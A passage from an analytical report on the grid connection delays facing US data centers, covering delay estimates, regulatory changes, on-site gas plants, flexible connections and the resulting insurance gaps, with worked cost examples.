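where *H* is the head start, the number of months between requesting power and starting construction. If the result is negative, the power arrives before the building is ready.

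| Case | Building (months) | Grid (months) | Head start (months) | Without full power (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marsh's slower building and faster upgrade | 18 | 60 | 0 | 42 |
| The same, with power requested two years early | 18 | 60 | 24 | 18 |
| JLL's average wait of about four years | 18 | 48 | 0 | 30 |
| Low end of CBRE's range for core markets | 18 | 24 | 0 | 6 |
| Marsh's fastest building and slowest upgrade | 12 | 84 | 0 | 72 |

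Most developers request power before they start building, so 42 months is too high an estimate of the usual gap. Energy Central's *The 2026 Data Center Power Report* (2026), which summarizes research by Bloom Energy, reports that utilities believe they are about two years behind the dates the largest technology companies expect. Bloom sells on-site power equipment and benefits when customers worry about the grid, yet its figure is well below 42 months. Matt Landek, who runs JLL's data center division, put the average wait for power at four years. From this, *Data Centers Face Mounting Pressure from Energy Crunch* (Wardon, 2025) concludes that a finished building could wait another two to three years.

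Many sites get part of their power sooner. If existing lines can supply 30 MW of a 100 MW data center when the building opens, the owner can run 30% of it during the 42 months. The owner then loses as much use as if the whole site were idle for about 29 months.

Fortune (2025) described data centers in Santa Clara, California, that stood empty because they could not get power. Some of their customers trade stocks at high speed or operate self-driving cars and need computers close by, so these data centers can't simply move to a state with more electricity.

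### Where the 72 months come from

The 72-month maximum given above Lisay's article probably comes from CBRE's 2023 article, which put the usual delay from limited power at two to four years and the longest at six years, or 72 months.

The technology company TinyFish repeats CBRE's range of two to six years without citing it, writing that power constraints lengthen construction by 24 to 72 months in key markets. Howden could have taken its number from CBRE or from someone repeating it, but there is no direct proof. Marsh's figures give the same maximum, since a grid upgrade that takes seven years takes 72 months longer than a building that takes 12 months.

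By either route, a 72-month delay is an extreme case. CBRE reported typical delays of two to four years. Data centers took one to three years to build between 2015 and 2020, so an extra 72 months would turn a two-year project into an eight-year one. CBRE published these figures before much of the AI boom, and six-year delays may have become more common since. But JLL's average of just over four years covers the entire wait, including time the developer would have spent building anyway.

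### Do most projects run late?

Burke forecasts that 50% to 60% of data center projects will run late, meaning they won't be running within the one to two years that companies hope for. That share is not surprisingly high, because where the average connection takes four years, a developer can meet that target only by requesting power long before construction or by finding another supply.

The research firm Sightline Climate uses developers' planned opening dates instead. Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) reported that of 110 data centers due to open in 2025, 26% ran late and developers quietly changed the target dates of 10%. That makes 36% if the two groups don't overlap. Hiar's *Data center construction delays grow* (2026) reported that Sightline counted 140 projects planned for 2026, with 16 GW of demand, and expected 30% to 50% of them to be late.

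Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported from the same study that, in February 2026, up to 11 GW of the capacity due that year showed no signs of construction. Construction usually takes 12 to 18 months, so a project that broke ground that month would open between February and August 2027. If Sightline was right about the 11 GW, more than two thirds of the planned 16 GW would miss 2026 unless builders worked unusually fast. The late share would then be higher by capacity than by number of projects, which would mean large sites are more likely to be late.

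SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks individual data centers, disputes claims that half of the projects due in 2026 are late. Over six months, its forecast for the end of 2026 changed by about 1% for data centers that the largest technology companies build for themselves in North America, and by less than 5% for leased ones. SemiAnalysis attributes the higher estimates of delays to poor data, though it has an interest in saying so because it sells a competing dataset.

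Both firms could be partly right. Suppose a developer announces a June opening, SemiAnalysis forecasts December from the start, and the site opens in December. A count based on announcements would show a six-month delay, but SemiAnalysis would have no reason to revise its forecast. Its stable forecast is therefore good evidence against a sudden wave of new delays in 2026, but much weaker evidence that developers are opening sites on the dates they announced.

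The grid doesn't cause every delay, either. Martucci (2026) reports in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* that shortages of skilled labor and equipment, as well as local opposition, threaten even projects backed by large technology companies. According to Arshad, voters rejected data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on November 3, 2026. About half of the respondents in Foley's *2026 Data Center Survey Report* (2026) called energy the greatest obstacle, but projects most often broke down over regulation and permits. Burke's forecast of 50% to 60% therefore covers delays from all causes, although Burke ranks access to power among the top ones.

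### What regulators have changed

Federal and state governments split responsibility for connecting data centers to the grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees interstate transmission and wholesale power markets, while states oversee retail sales and most local power lines. A very large data center is a local customer, but it affects transmission across several states.

In October 2025 the Energy Department asked FERC to take a larger role in connecting big customers to high-voltage lines. In June 2026 FERC found that the major regional grid operators' rules for large customers appeared inadequate, and ordered the operators to defend them or propose better ones. FERC commissioner David LaCerte, quoted in Howland's *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision* (2026), said FERC would dictate the solutions if the operators failed to fix the problems.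 Sorg and Paullin (2026) reported in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that the orders stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted.

PJM first planned to cut power to large customers that did not bring matching new generation. In October, FERC rejected most of the plan because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). PJM proposed its one-year joint review the following month. Other operators' filings covered flexible connections, rules for customers that bring their own capacity, and clearer information about costs.

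Reviewing new power plants and data centers together could prevent some wasted work. If a new gas plant and a new data center want to connect near each other, the plant may supply the data center without sending much power over distant lines. Engineers who study the two separately could design grid upgrades that neither needs. But a joint review works only if both projects stay on schedule, and most power plants in the connection queue never open.

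Texas has taken a different approach to fees. DiGangi (2026) reported in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* that the state's utility commission adopted softer connection rules in September 2026 than it had proposed in March. The final rules dropped a nonrefundable fee and gave developers more time to reach the milestones for energizing their sites. Texas also has a process called Batch Zero that studies many large customers as a group, so that one withdrawal doesn't have to restart a long series of separate studies. In its November 2026 report, BloombergNEF found no evidence yet of a positive effect.

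BloombergNEF concluded that most such policies, in the United States and abroad, are too new for anyone to measure how they affect waiting times. The clearest result so far comes from Ohio, where Ohio Power's special terms for large customers cut the utility's list of requested demand from more than 30 GW to 13 GW. This supports BloombergNEF's view that financial commitments filter out weak projects better than paperwork does. It also suggests that the Texas commission made a mistake by dropping its fee, at least if it wanted a shorter queue.

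Removing requests from the queue shortens the total wait by a smaller percentage than it shortens the queue. If engineers work through requests at a steady pace, removing 57% of them might cut a 12-month wait for a study to about five months. A customer whose grid upgrade takes 60 months in total would then wait about 53 months. Even abolishing the study would leave 48 months, because the upgrade would still need transformers and trained line crews.

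CBRE's *Midyear Outlook* (2026) forecasts faster development on new sites in parts of the country where power now arrives sooner. Power could be arriving sooner because of new rules, because utilities ordered equipment years ago, or because developers are choosing places with spare capacity.

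## What do developers, utilities and insurers do while the grid catches up?

Developers who can't get enough grid power can build power plants at the data center, accept a flexible connection, or wait and open the site in stages. Many combine these options, for example by running on gas engines until the utility finishes a substation. On-site generation moves risks from the utility to the data center's owner, so insurers and brokers such as Howden follow the subject.

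### Power plants beside the data center

On-site generation saves time mainly because developers don't have to wait for the grid. They can get permits for on-site plants and build them without approval from utilities or regional grid operators, according to Day and Chediak (2026), in *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%*. Developers still need air-quality permits and a fuel supply, which often requires a new gas pipeline.

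The time saved depends on the equipment. The most efficient gas plants use large turbines and turn the waste heat into more electricity. But buyers wait about three years for one, at most a year less than the four-year wait for the grid. Developers are therefore buying reciprocating engines, which work like very large truck engines, and small turbines derived from jet engines. Manufacturers can deliver both much sooner. Martos (2026), of the research group Global Energy Monitor, found that the engine capacity planned for US data centers more than tripled in six months, to 45 GW.

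Some sites use fuel cells, which make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction rather than by burning it. Batteries can cover short gaps and smooth out sudden changes in demand.

Swings in power demand are a bigger problem for a site with its own plant. When a data center trains an AI model, all of its processors start and stop heavy work together. An equipment maker says in Malik's (2026) *AI's Volatile Power Demand Is Damaging Its Own Data Centers* that half the power demand of a one-gigawatt site can appear and disappear every few seconds. Many power plants share a 500 MW swing on the grid, but at an isolated site a few dozen engines have to absorb all of it. ITPro's *Data center industry faces ticking power time bomb* warns that such swings can damage engines and turbines, and that the lithium-ion batteries that protect them wear out quickly when used this way.

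On-site power is also expensive. S&P Global's *Data center power demand to more than double by 2030* (2026) puts the full cost at $160 to $170 per megawatt-hour, including spare units and control equipment. The cost has risen 30% to 50% in two years and is at least twice what large customers typically pay for grid power. Sites need spare units because engines break down and need servicing. A 100 MW site with 10 MW engines might install twelve so that it can keep running with two out of service.

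Developers pay these prices because computers earn far more than their electricity costs. Suppose a 100 MW data center draws 90 MW on average and earns $500 million a year before power costs. It uses about 788,000 megawatt-hours a year, which cost $130 million at an on-site price of $165 per megawatt-hour and $63 million at a grid price of $80. On-site power costs an extra $67 million a year, but opening a year earlier brings in $370 million after the power bill. Rhodium Group's *Assessing Data Center Power Options with the Transition Acceleration Framework* (2026) likewise points out that the chips are worth far more than the power equipment and earn nothing until they have power. The hypothetical example somewhat overstates the loss from waiting, since a developer who waits can buy newer chips.

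### How much on-site power is real?

Very little on-site gas power was running in early 2026. Counts of planned capacity are far larger, and they differ because groups include different projects.

| On-site gas power for data centers | Capacity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Operating worldwide, March 2026 | 2 GW | Bloomberg Government |
| Under construction in the US, mid-2026 | 16.9 GW | Martos |
| Announced or in preparation in the US, mid-2026 | about 172 GW | Martos |
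| Announced in the US, July 2026 | 124 GW | BloombergNEF |

The operating figure comes from Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). Martos's two figures add up to 189 GW, nearly double the total six months earlier. Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming — maybe* (2026) applied the doubling to all planned US gas plants, but their total capacity grew by only half, from 252 to 378 GW.

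Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* found 46 data centers planning a combined 56 GW of their own power, an average of 1.2 GW each. Small data centers rarely appear in such lists, probably because a power plant with its own spare units and maintenance crew costs too much per megawatt at a small site.

Martos reports that more than half of the planned power projects for data centers have no named manufacturer for their turbines or engines, and nearly a quarter have no start year. Cleanview's founder, cited in Human Progress' *US data centers are driving a surge in gas fired power projects*, estimates that about 30% of proposed US gas projects have historically reached operation. At that rate, about 57 GW of the 189 GW would reach operation. Data center developers may do better because they have more money and more urgency than most power plant builders. But many are new to the business, and Canary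 Media's *Data center demand is soaring, and off-grid gas won't fix the problem* notes a shortage of workers who can maintain turbines.

To reach Howden's 110 GW by 2030, developers would have to finish almost 60% of this pipeline within about four years. S&P Global expects on-site plants to meet about a quarter of new data center demand by 2030, but in Howden's scenario they would have to meet nearly 90%.

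The grid has never connected more than 10 GW of new data center demand in one year, according to BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026). If that remains the limit, the firm estimates that developers must build 48 GW of on-site gas power by 2035 to meet its forecast of 194 GW of data centers.

That result depends heavily on the limit. Each additional gigawatt the grid connects per year reduces the need for on-site plants by about 10 GW over ten years. At the 13 GW that 451 Research's figures imply for 2025, the need would fall to about 18 GW, if the two firms count in the same way. At 7 GW, which Canary Media gives as the record, it would rise to about 78 GW.

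According to S&P Global, the pipeline company Energy Transfer said in May 2026 that it would supply the power plant at Nexus Hubbard, a campus under development in Central Texas, with 150 million cubic feet of gas a day from the end of the year. That is enough for roughly 700 MW of steady output from engines or simple turbines. The computers may start later than the gas deliveries. In Ohio, Meta already uses modular gas turbines to run servers that were in temporary tents as of June, according to Canary Media.

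### Emissions, and temporary plants that stay

BloombergNEF estimated in November 2026 that the on-site gas plants announced for US data centers will emit 345 million metric tons of greenhouse gases a year if developers build and run them all. It said the resulting increase would equal 10% of the US power sector's 2025 emissions. Bloomberg Philanthropies, which campaigns for clean energy, commissioned the report.

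Three months earlier, Day and Chediak had estimated 20% from BloombergNEF's data on 99 proposed plants. They assumed the plants would run at 60% of full output and emit 318 million tons a year, compared with 1,485 million for the whole power sector.

BloombergNEF's 10% is probably a net increase, after subtracting what the grid would have emitted to supply the same data centers. It can't be the plants' total emissions, because BloombergNEF's 345 million tons is 23% of the sector's emissions. Day and Chediak's assumptions imply about 0.48 tons per megawatt-hour, while the average for US electricity in 2025 was about 0.34. Subtracting emissions at the grid's average rate from the 345 million tons leaves an increase of around 7%, much closer to 10% than to 23%. The 10% figure is the better guide if the data centers would otherwise run on grid power, and the 23% figure is better if they would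 not exist without their own plants.

Both calculations assume that every announced plant gets built. If only 30% do, the 345 million tons falls to about 100 million.

BloombergNEF is more worried that plants meant to be temporary will keep running after the grid connection arrives. Owners can't recover all the money they spent on an engine by switching it off. If gas costs $4 per million British thermal units, fuel and maintenance might cost $45 per megawatt-hour. Grid power at $80 per megawatt-hour would then be more expensive than running the existing plant, even though it would be cheaper than building a new one on site.

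Most analysts nevertheless expect data centers to move to the grid eventually because it is more reliable and costs less overall, according to S&P Global. Contracts will probably affect which ones move. A company that rents engines for three years can return them, while one that has bought a large plant and signed a 15-year gas contract has good reason to keep both. Some owners will keep their plants only as backup, which would cut most of the emissions.

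### Rules that require new sites to bring power

Governments can also require data centers to add new electricity supply as a condition of connecting to the grid. These rules are often called "bring your own generation", though the new plants can be elsewhere and feed the grid. BloombergNEF finds that such rules can speed up connections, but that developers in many US regions can meet them with new gas plants. Ireland also allows gas, but requires data centers to match 80% of their annual demand with additional renewable energy.

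Delaware adopted a stricter rule on August 26, 2026, when the governor signed a package of energy bills, as the Delaware Office of the Governor's *Governor Matt Meyer Signs Energy Consumer Protection Legislation* (2026) announced. According to its official summary, the Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill 445* (2026) requires large energy users to produce renewable energy in the state and, by their tenth year of operation, to produce as much energy there as they use. Delaware Public Media's *Slate of energy bills get Governor Meyer's signature* (2026) reports that the ten-year plan is for sites that can't bring all of their own power immediately.

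While the bill was pending, the local news site Spotlight Delaware reported that data centers would have to produce a quarter of their energy when they open. It also described the renewable requirement differently, reporting that this production has to follow the state's renewable energy standard, which sets a 40% share for utilities. If that is right, gas could supply much of the rest.

Meeting the requirement with solar alone would take a lot of land. The hypothetical 100 MW data center uses 788,000 megawatt-hours a year. Solar panels in Delaware average perhaps 18% of their maximum output over a year, so the site would need about 500 MW of panels on roughly 3,000 acres. A quarter of that at opening would still be 125 MW. The full 500 MW would match the site's use over the year but produce nothing at night, so the data center would still need the grid or another source of power.

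Delaware's rule therefore protects other customers more than it speeds up data centers. Governor Meyer defended it by saying that workers, seniors and small businesses should not pay for the wealthiest companies' electricity. Developers may choose a neighboring state without such a law, and a site in Maryland or Pennsylvania would still draw on the same PJM grid.

### Connections that the utility can cut

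A flexible connection uses the grid's spare capacity outside its busiest hours. Suppose a region's power plants and lines can serve 100 GW, and demand exceeds 90 GW for only 85 hours a year. The region could connect 10 GW of data centers immediately if they agreed to draw less power in those hours.

Norris and colleagues at Duke University applied this reasoning to most of the country in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025). They collected hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 regional grids that serve about 95% of US peak demand. They then added a constant new load to each grid and reduced it whenever the total would have exceeded the region's past summer or winter peak. The grid can take more new customers if those customers agree to give up more electricity over the year.

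| Share of the new load's yearly electricity cut | New load the grids could take | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |

A quarter of one percent of a year is 22 hours, but the cuts are spread over 85 hours because most are partial. In almost 90% of the affected hours, at least half of the new load could keep running. The 76 GW is more than all US data centers' power demand in 2025. The 126 GW in the last row is about how much data center demand would grow by 2030 in Howden's scenario.

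These figures are best read as an upper limit. The calculation assumes that electricity can reach every part of a region, but a data center behind an overloaded line might have to cut its use far more often. It also assumes that a grid can safely serve its past peak in many more hours of the year. PJM already has less firm capacity than its reliability standard requires, and power plants need months of low demand for maintenance. Electric cars and new factories will compete for the same spare capacity. The Duke researchers warned against concluding that the country can meet its needs without building more.

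Running 76 GW of new load almost constantly would take about 660 TWh a year, or 15% of US generation in 2025. Existing plants would have to burn much more fuel, which could raise electricity prices even without blackouts.

*Flexible Data Centers* (2025), a later study by the software companies Camus Energy and encoord and researchers at Princeton University, looked at individual sites in PJM's territory, where power lines matter as well as power plants. It estimated that data centers could connect three to five years sooner by combining flexible connections with their own capacity. Camus sells software for managing such connections, so it benefits from that conclusion.

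*Data centres for grids*, published in October 2026 by the energy research group Ember, estimates that only 3% of data center capacity is available for load shifting, or moving computing work to another hour or place. A 100 MW site could then cut its use by 3 MW when asked, far too little for the deepest cuts in the Duke calculation. Ember finds that on-site generation can relieve the grid more, and that combining it with load shifting works best.

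Ember had limited data and relied on assumptions from earlier research. A 2025 experiment in Phoenix suggests that AI sites can do better. The software company Emerald AI and its partners, including Oracle and Nvidia, cut the power use of a cluster of 256 processors by 25% for three hours during high demand, while keeping the computing work within agreed limits. The cluster was tiny compared with a gigawatt campus, and the test covered jobs that its operators had chosen as flexible.

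Operators of the largest AI training runs regularly save their progress, so they can resume after an interruption. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that one run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days and still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. A planned power reduction with an hour's notice should do less harm than those interruptions did. Tony Lenoir of 451 Research told S&P Global that if a power outage cuts off a job, "you generally have to start the whole thing all over again", but that is too strong for the largest runs. Services that answer users in real time have less room to pause, though their owners can sometimes send requests to another site.

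Data centers can also switch to batteries or generators during a cut and keep all their computers running. Most already have diesel generators for emergencies, but air-quality permits often limit how many hours they may run.

Some arrangements for reducing data centers' power use are already in force. In August 2025, Google announced agreements with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority to reduce its machine-learning work when their grids are strained. A 2025 Texas law requires large new customers to accept power cuts during grid emergencies. A companion act in Delaware's package requires large sites to accept interruptions unless they build new generation in the state (Delaware General Assembly, 2026). The Texas and Delaware rules do not promise an earlier connection in return, so they protect the grid but do little by themselves to shorten the wait.

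### Waiting, or opening in stages

Many developers wait for power. They are still seeking it for about 600 GW of proposed US data centers, while developers of 183 GW have signed construction or electricity supply agreements with utilities, according to Business Report's *The US data center boom isn't dying*. The 600 GW surely includes many duplicates and speculative projects.

Waiting for power costs a developer least before construction starts. Suppose a 100 MW site needs a $1 billion building and $3 billion of computers, and the developer borrows at 8%. These figures are invented, but the proportions are realistic. Interest on the finished, empty building is $80 million a year. Once the computers are installed, interest rises to $320 million a year, and the computers also lose value quickly. A developer who holds only the land and a place in the grid connection queue pays a small fraction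 of either amount.

According to BloombergNEF, the largest technology companies spend about three years on a data center project before breaking ground, and other developers spend 5.7 years. That time includes planning, permits and financing as well as waiting for power. It helps explain why few finished data centers sit completely idle, even though getting power from the grid takes much longer than construction.

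Opening in stages brings in some money sooner. The table compares the options for the hypothetical data center that earns $500 million a year before power costs, if the utility can supply 30 MW now and the rest in three years.

| Choice | Earnings over three years, after paying for power |
|---|---|
| Flexible connection, with 0.25% of use cut | about $1,310 million |
| On-site generation at $165 per megawatt-hour | about $1,110 million |
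| 30 MW of grid power until full service arrives | about $390 million |
| Waiting | none |

The flexible connection performs best because it gives almost full use at the grid price. The table excludes the cost of the site and any batteries, and it assumes that the utility offers such a connection and that engines are available immediately. Where the local lines have no room even in quiet hours, a flexible connection is of little use, and on-site generation is the only way to open at full capacity.

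### What changes for insurers

At an ordinary data center, the utility carries the risks of producing and delivering power, and the operator carries those of the building and its computers. Insurers have standard policies for that arrangement. The broker Brown & Brown explains in Captive International's *Data centres create complex challenge with hybrid risks* (2026) that an operator with its own power plant also takes on mechanical breakdown, interruptions in fuel supply, battery fires and pollution claims. One event can also stop both the power plant and the computers.

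Brown & Brown's *Powering the Future of Digital Infrastructure* calls companies that run power plants at data centers "quasi-utilities". Insurers who know data centers often know little about power plants, and power plant specialists may not want to insure billions of dollars' worth of computers beside a plant. Cover is therefore scarcer and more expensive than for a site on the grid, and its terms are stricter. Howden says it already handles insurance for 275,000 MW of generation and storage worldwide.

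An ordinary property policy pays to repair insured property after physical damage from a covered cause, such as a fire. Business interruption cover, usually part of the same policy, pays for income lost because of that damage. Many power failures at data centers damage nothing on the site. The broker Gallagher's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) lists such failures among the main gaps in existing insurance, along with failures at an outside supplier and on the lines between a power plant and the data center. Rosanes' (2026) *Data center business interruption exposure starts outside the building* and Wood's (2026) *The data centre risk that rarely triggers a damage-based policy*, both in the trade press for brokers, cover the same problem.

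Non-damage business interruption cover is meant for these losses. It pays for income lost after an event named in the policy, such as a failure of the fuel supply, even if nothing at the insured site is damaged. Policies normally set a maximum payment and a waiting period before payments begin.

Suppose the invented data center runs entirely on its own gas engines. A severe freeze reduces gas production hundreds of miles away, and the pipeline company stops deliveries for five days. The engines and computers are undamaged, but the site has no power. It loses about $1.37 million a day, or $6.85 million in total, before any penalties it owes to customers.

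The ordinary property policy pays nothing, because no insured property was damaged. An extension for suppliers' failures might help, but many require physical damage at the supplier, and the owner and insurer could argue for months over whether a frozen gas well counts. A non-damage policy that names fuel interruption and has a 48-hour waiting period would pay about $4.1 million for the last three days, and the owner would bear the loss for the first two.

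If an engine had failed instead, the owner would turn to equipment breakdown cover. Bracewell's *Data Center Insurance Boom May Obscure Claims Difficulty* (2026) explains that this cover can fill gaps in standard property insurance. But breakdown policies generally exclude gradual wear, so if swings in AI demand wear out engines and batteries early, as Malik describes, the owner will usually have to pay for replacements.

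### Insurance for a late opening

Delay-in-start-up cover pays for lost income or continuing costs, such as loan interest, when insured damage during construction pushes a data center's opening past the planned date. It can pay for the months of delay after a crane drops a transformer, but an ordinary policy pays nothing if the manufacturer delivers an undamaged transformer a year late.

Long waits for equipment can also exhaust this cover. If a replacement transformer takes 30 months to arrive, and the policy pays for at most 18 months after a two-month waiting period, the owner bears the losses for the other 12 months, even though the damage itself was insured.

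Developers who order equipment early to avoid such delays have to store it, which creates another gap in their insurance cover. Gallagher reports that construction policies might cover $10 million to $20 million of equipment stored off site, but one of its clients had $130 million worth in storage and needed a change to its policy. Construction policies also tend not to cover the computers, the most valuable part of a data center, according to Clyde & Co's *Data Centres at the Core* (2026).

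Opening in stages complicates claims further. The working part of the site usually has an operating policy, while the unfinished part has a construction policy. If a fire in an unfinished hall cuts power to a working one, the owner may have to claim on both, and the insurers may disagree about who pays for the lost income. Settling these claims is harder on very large projects because many insurers share each policy.

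A late grid connection is the hardest of these losses to insure because it is so likely. If 50% to 60% of projects run late, as Burke expects, and the average delay costs $100 million, an insurer covering all of them would need about $55 million per project just to pay claims. Few developers would buy cover at that price, and those who did would probably be the ones who already expected a delay. Insurers can more easily cover a narrower event, such as a delay beyond a date the utility has guaranteed. If the utility won't guarantee a date, developers have to deal with the risk in their contracts, for example by agreeing with tenants and lenders that deadlines will move if the connection is late.
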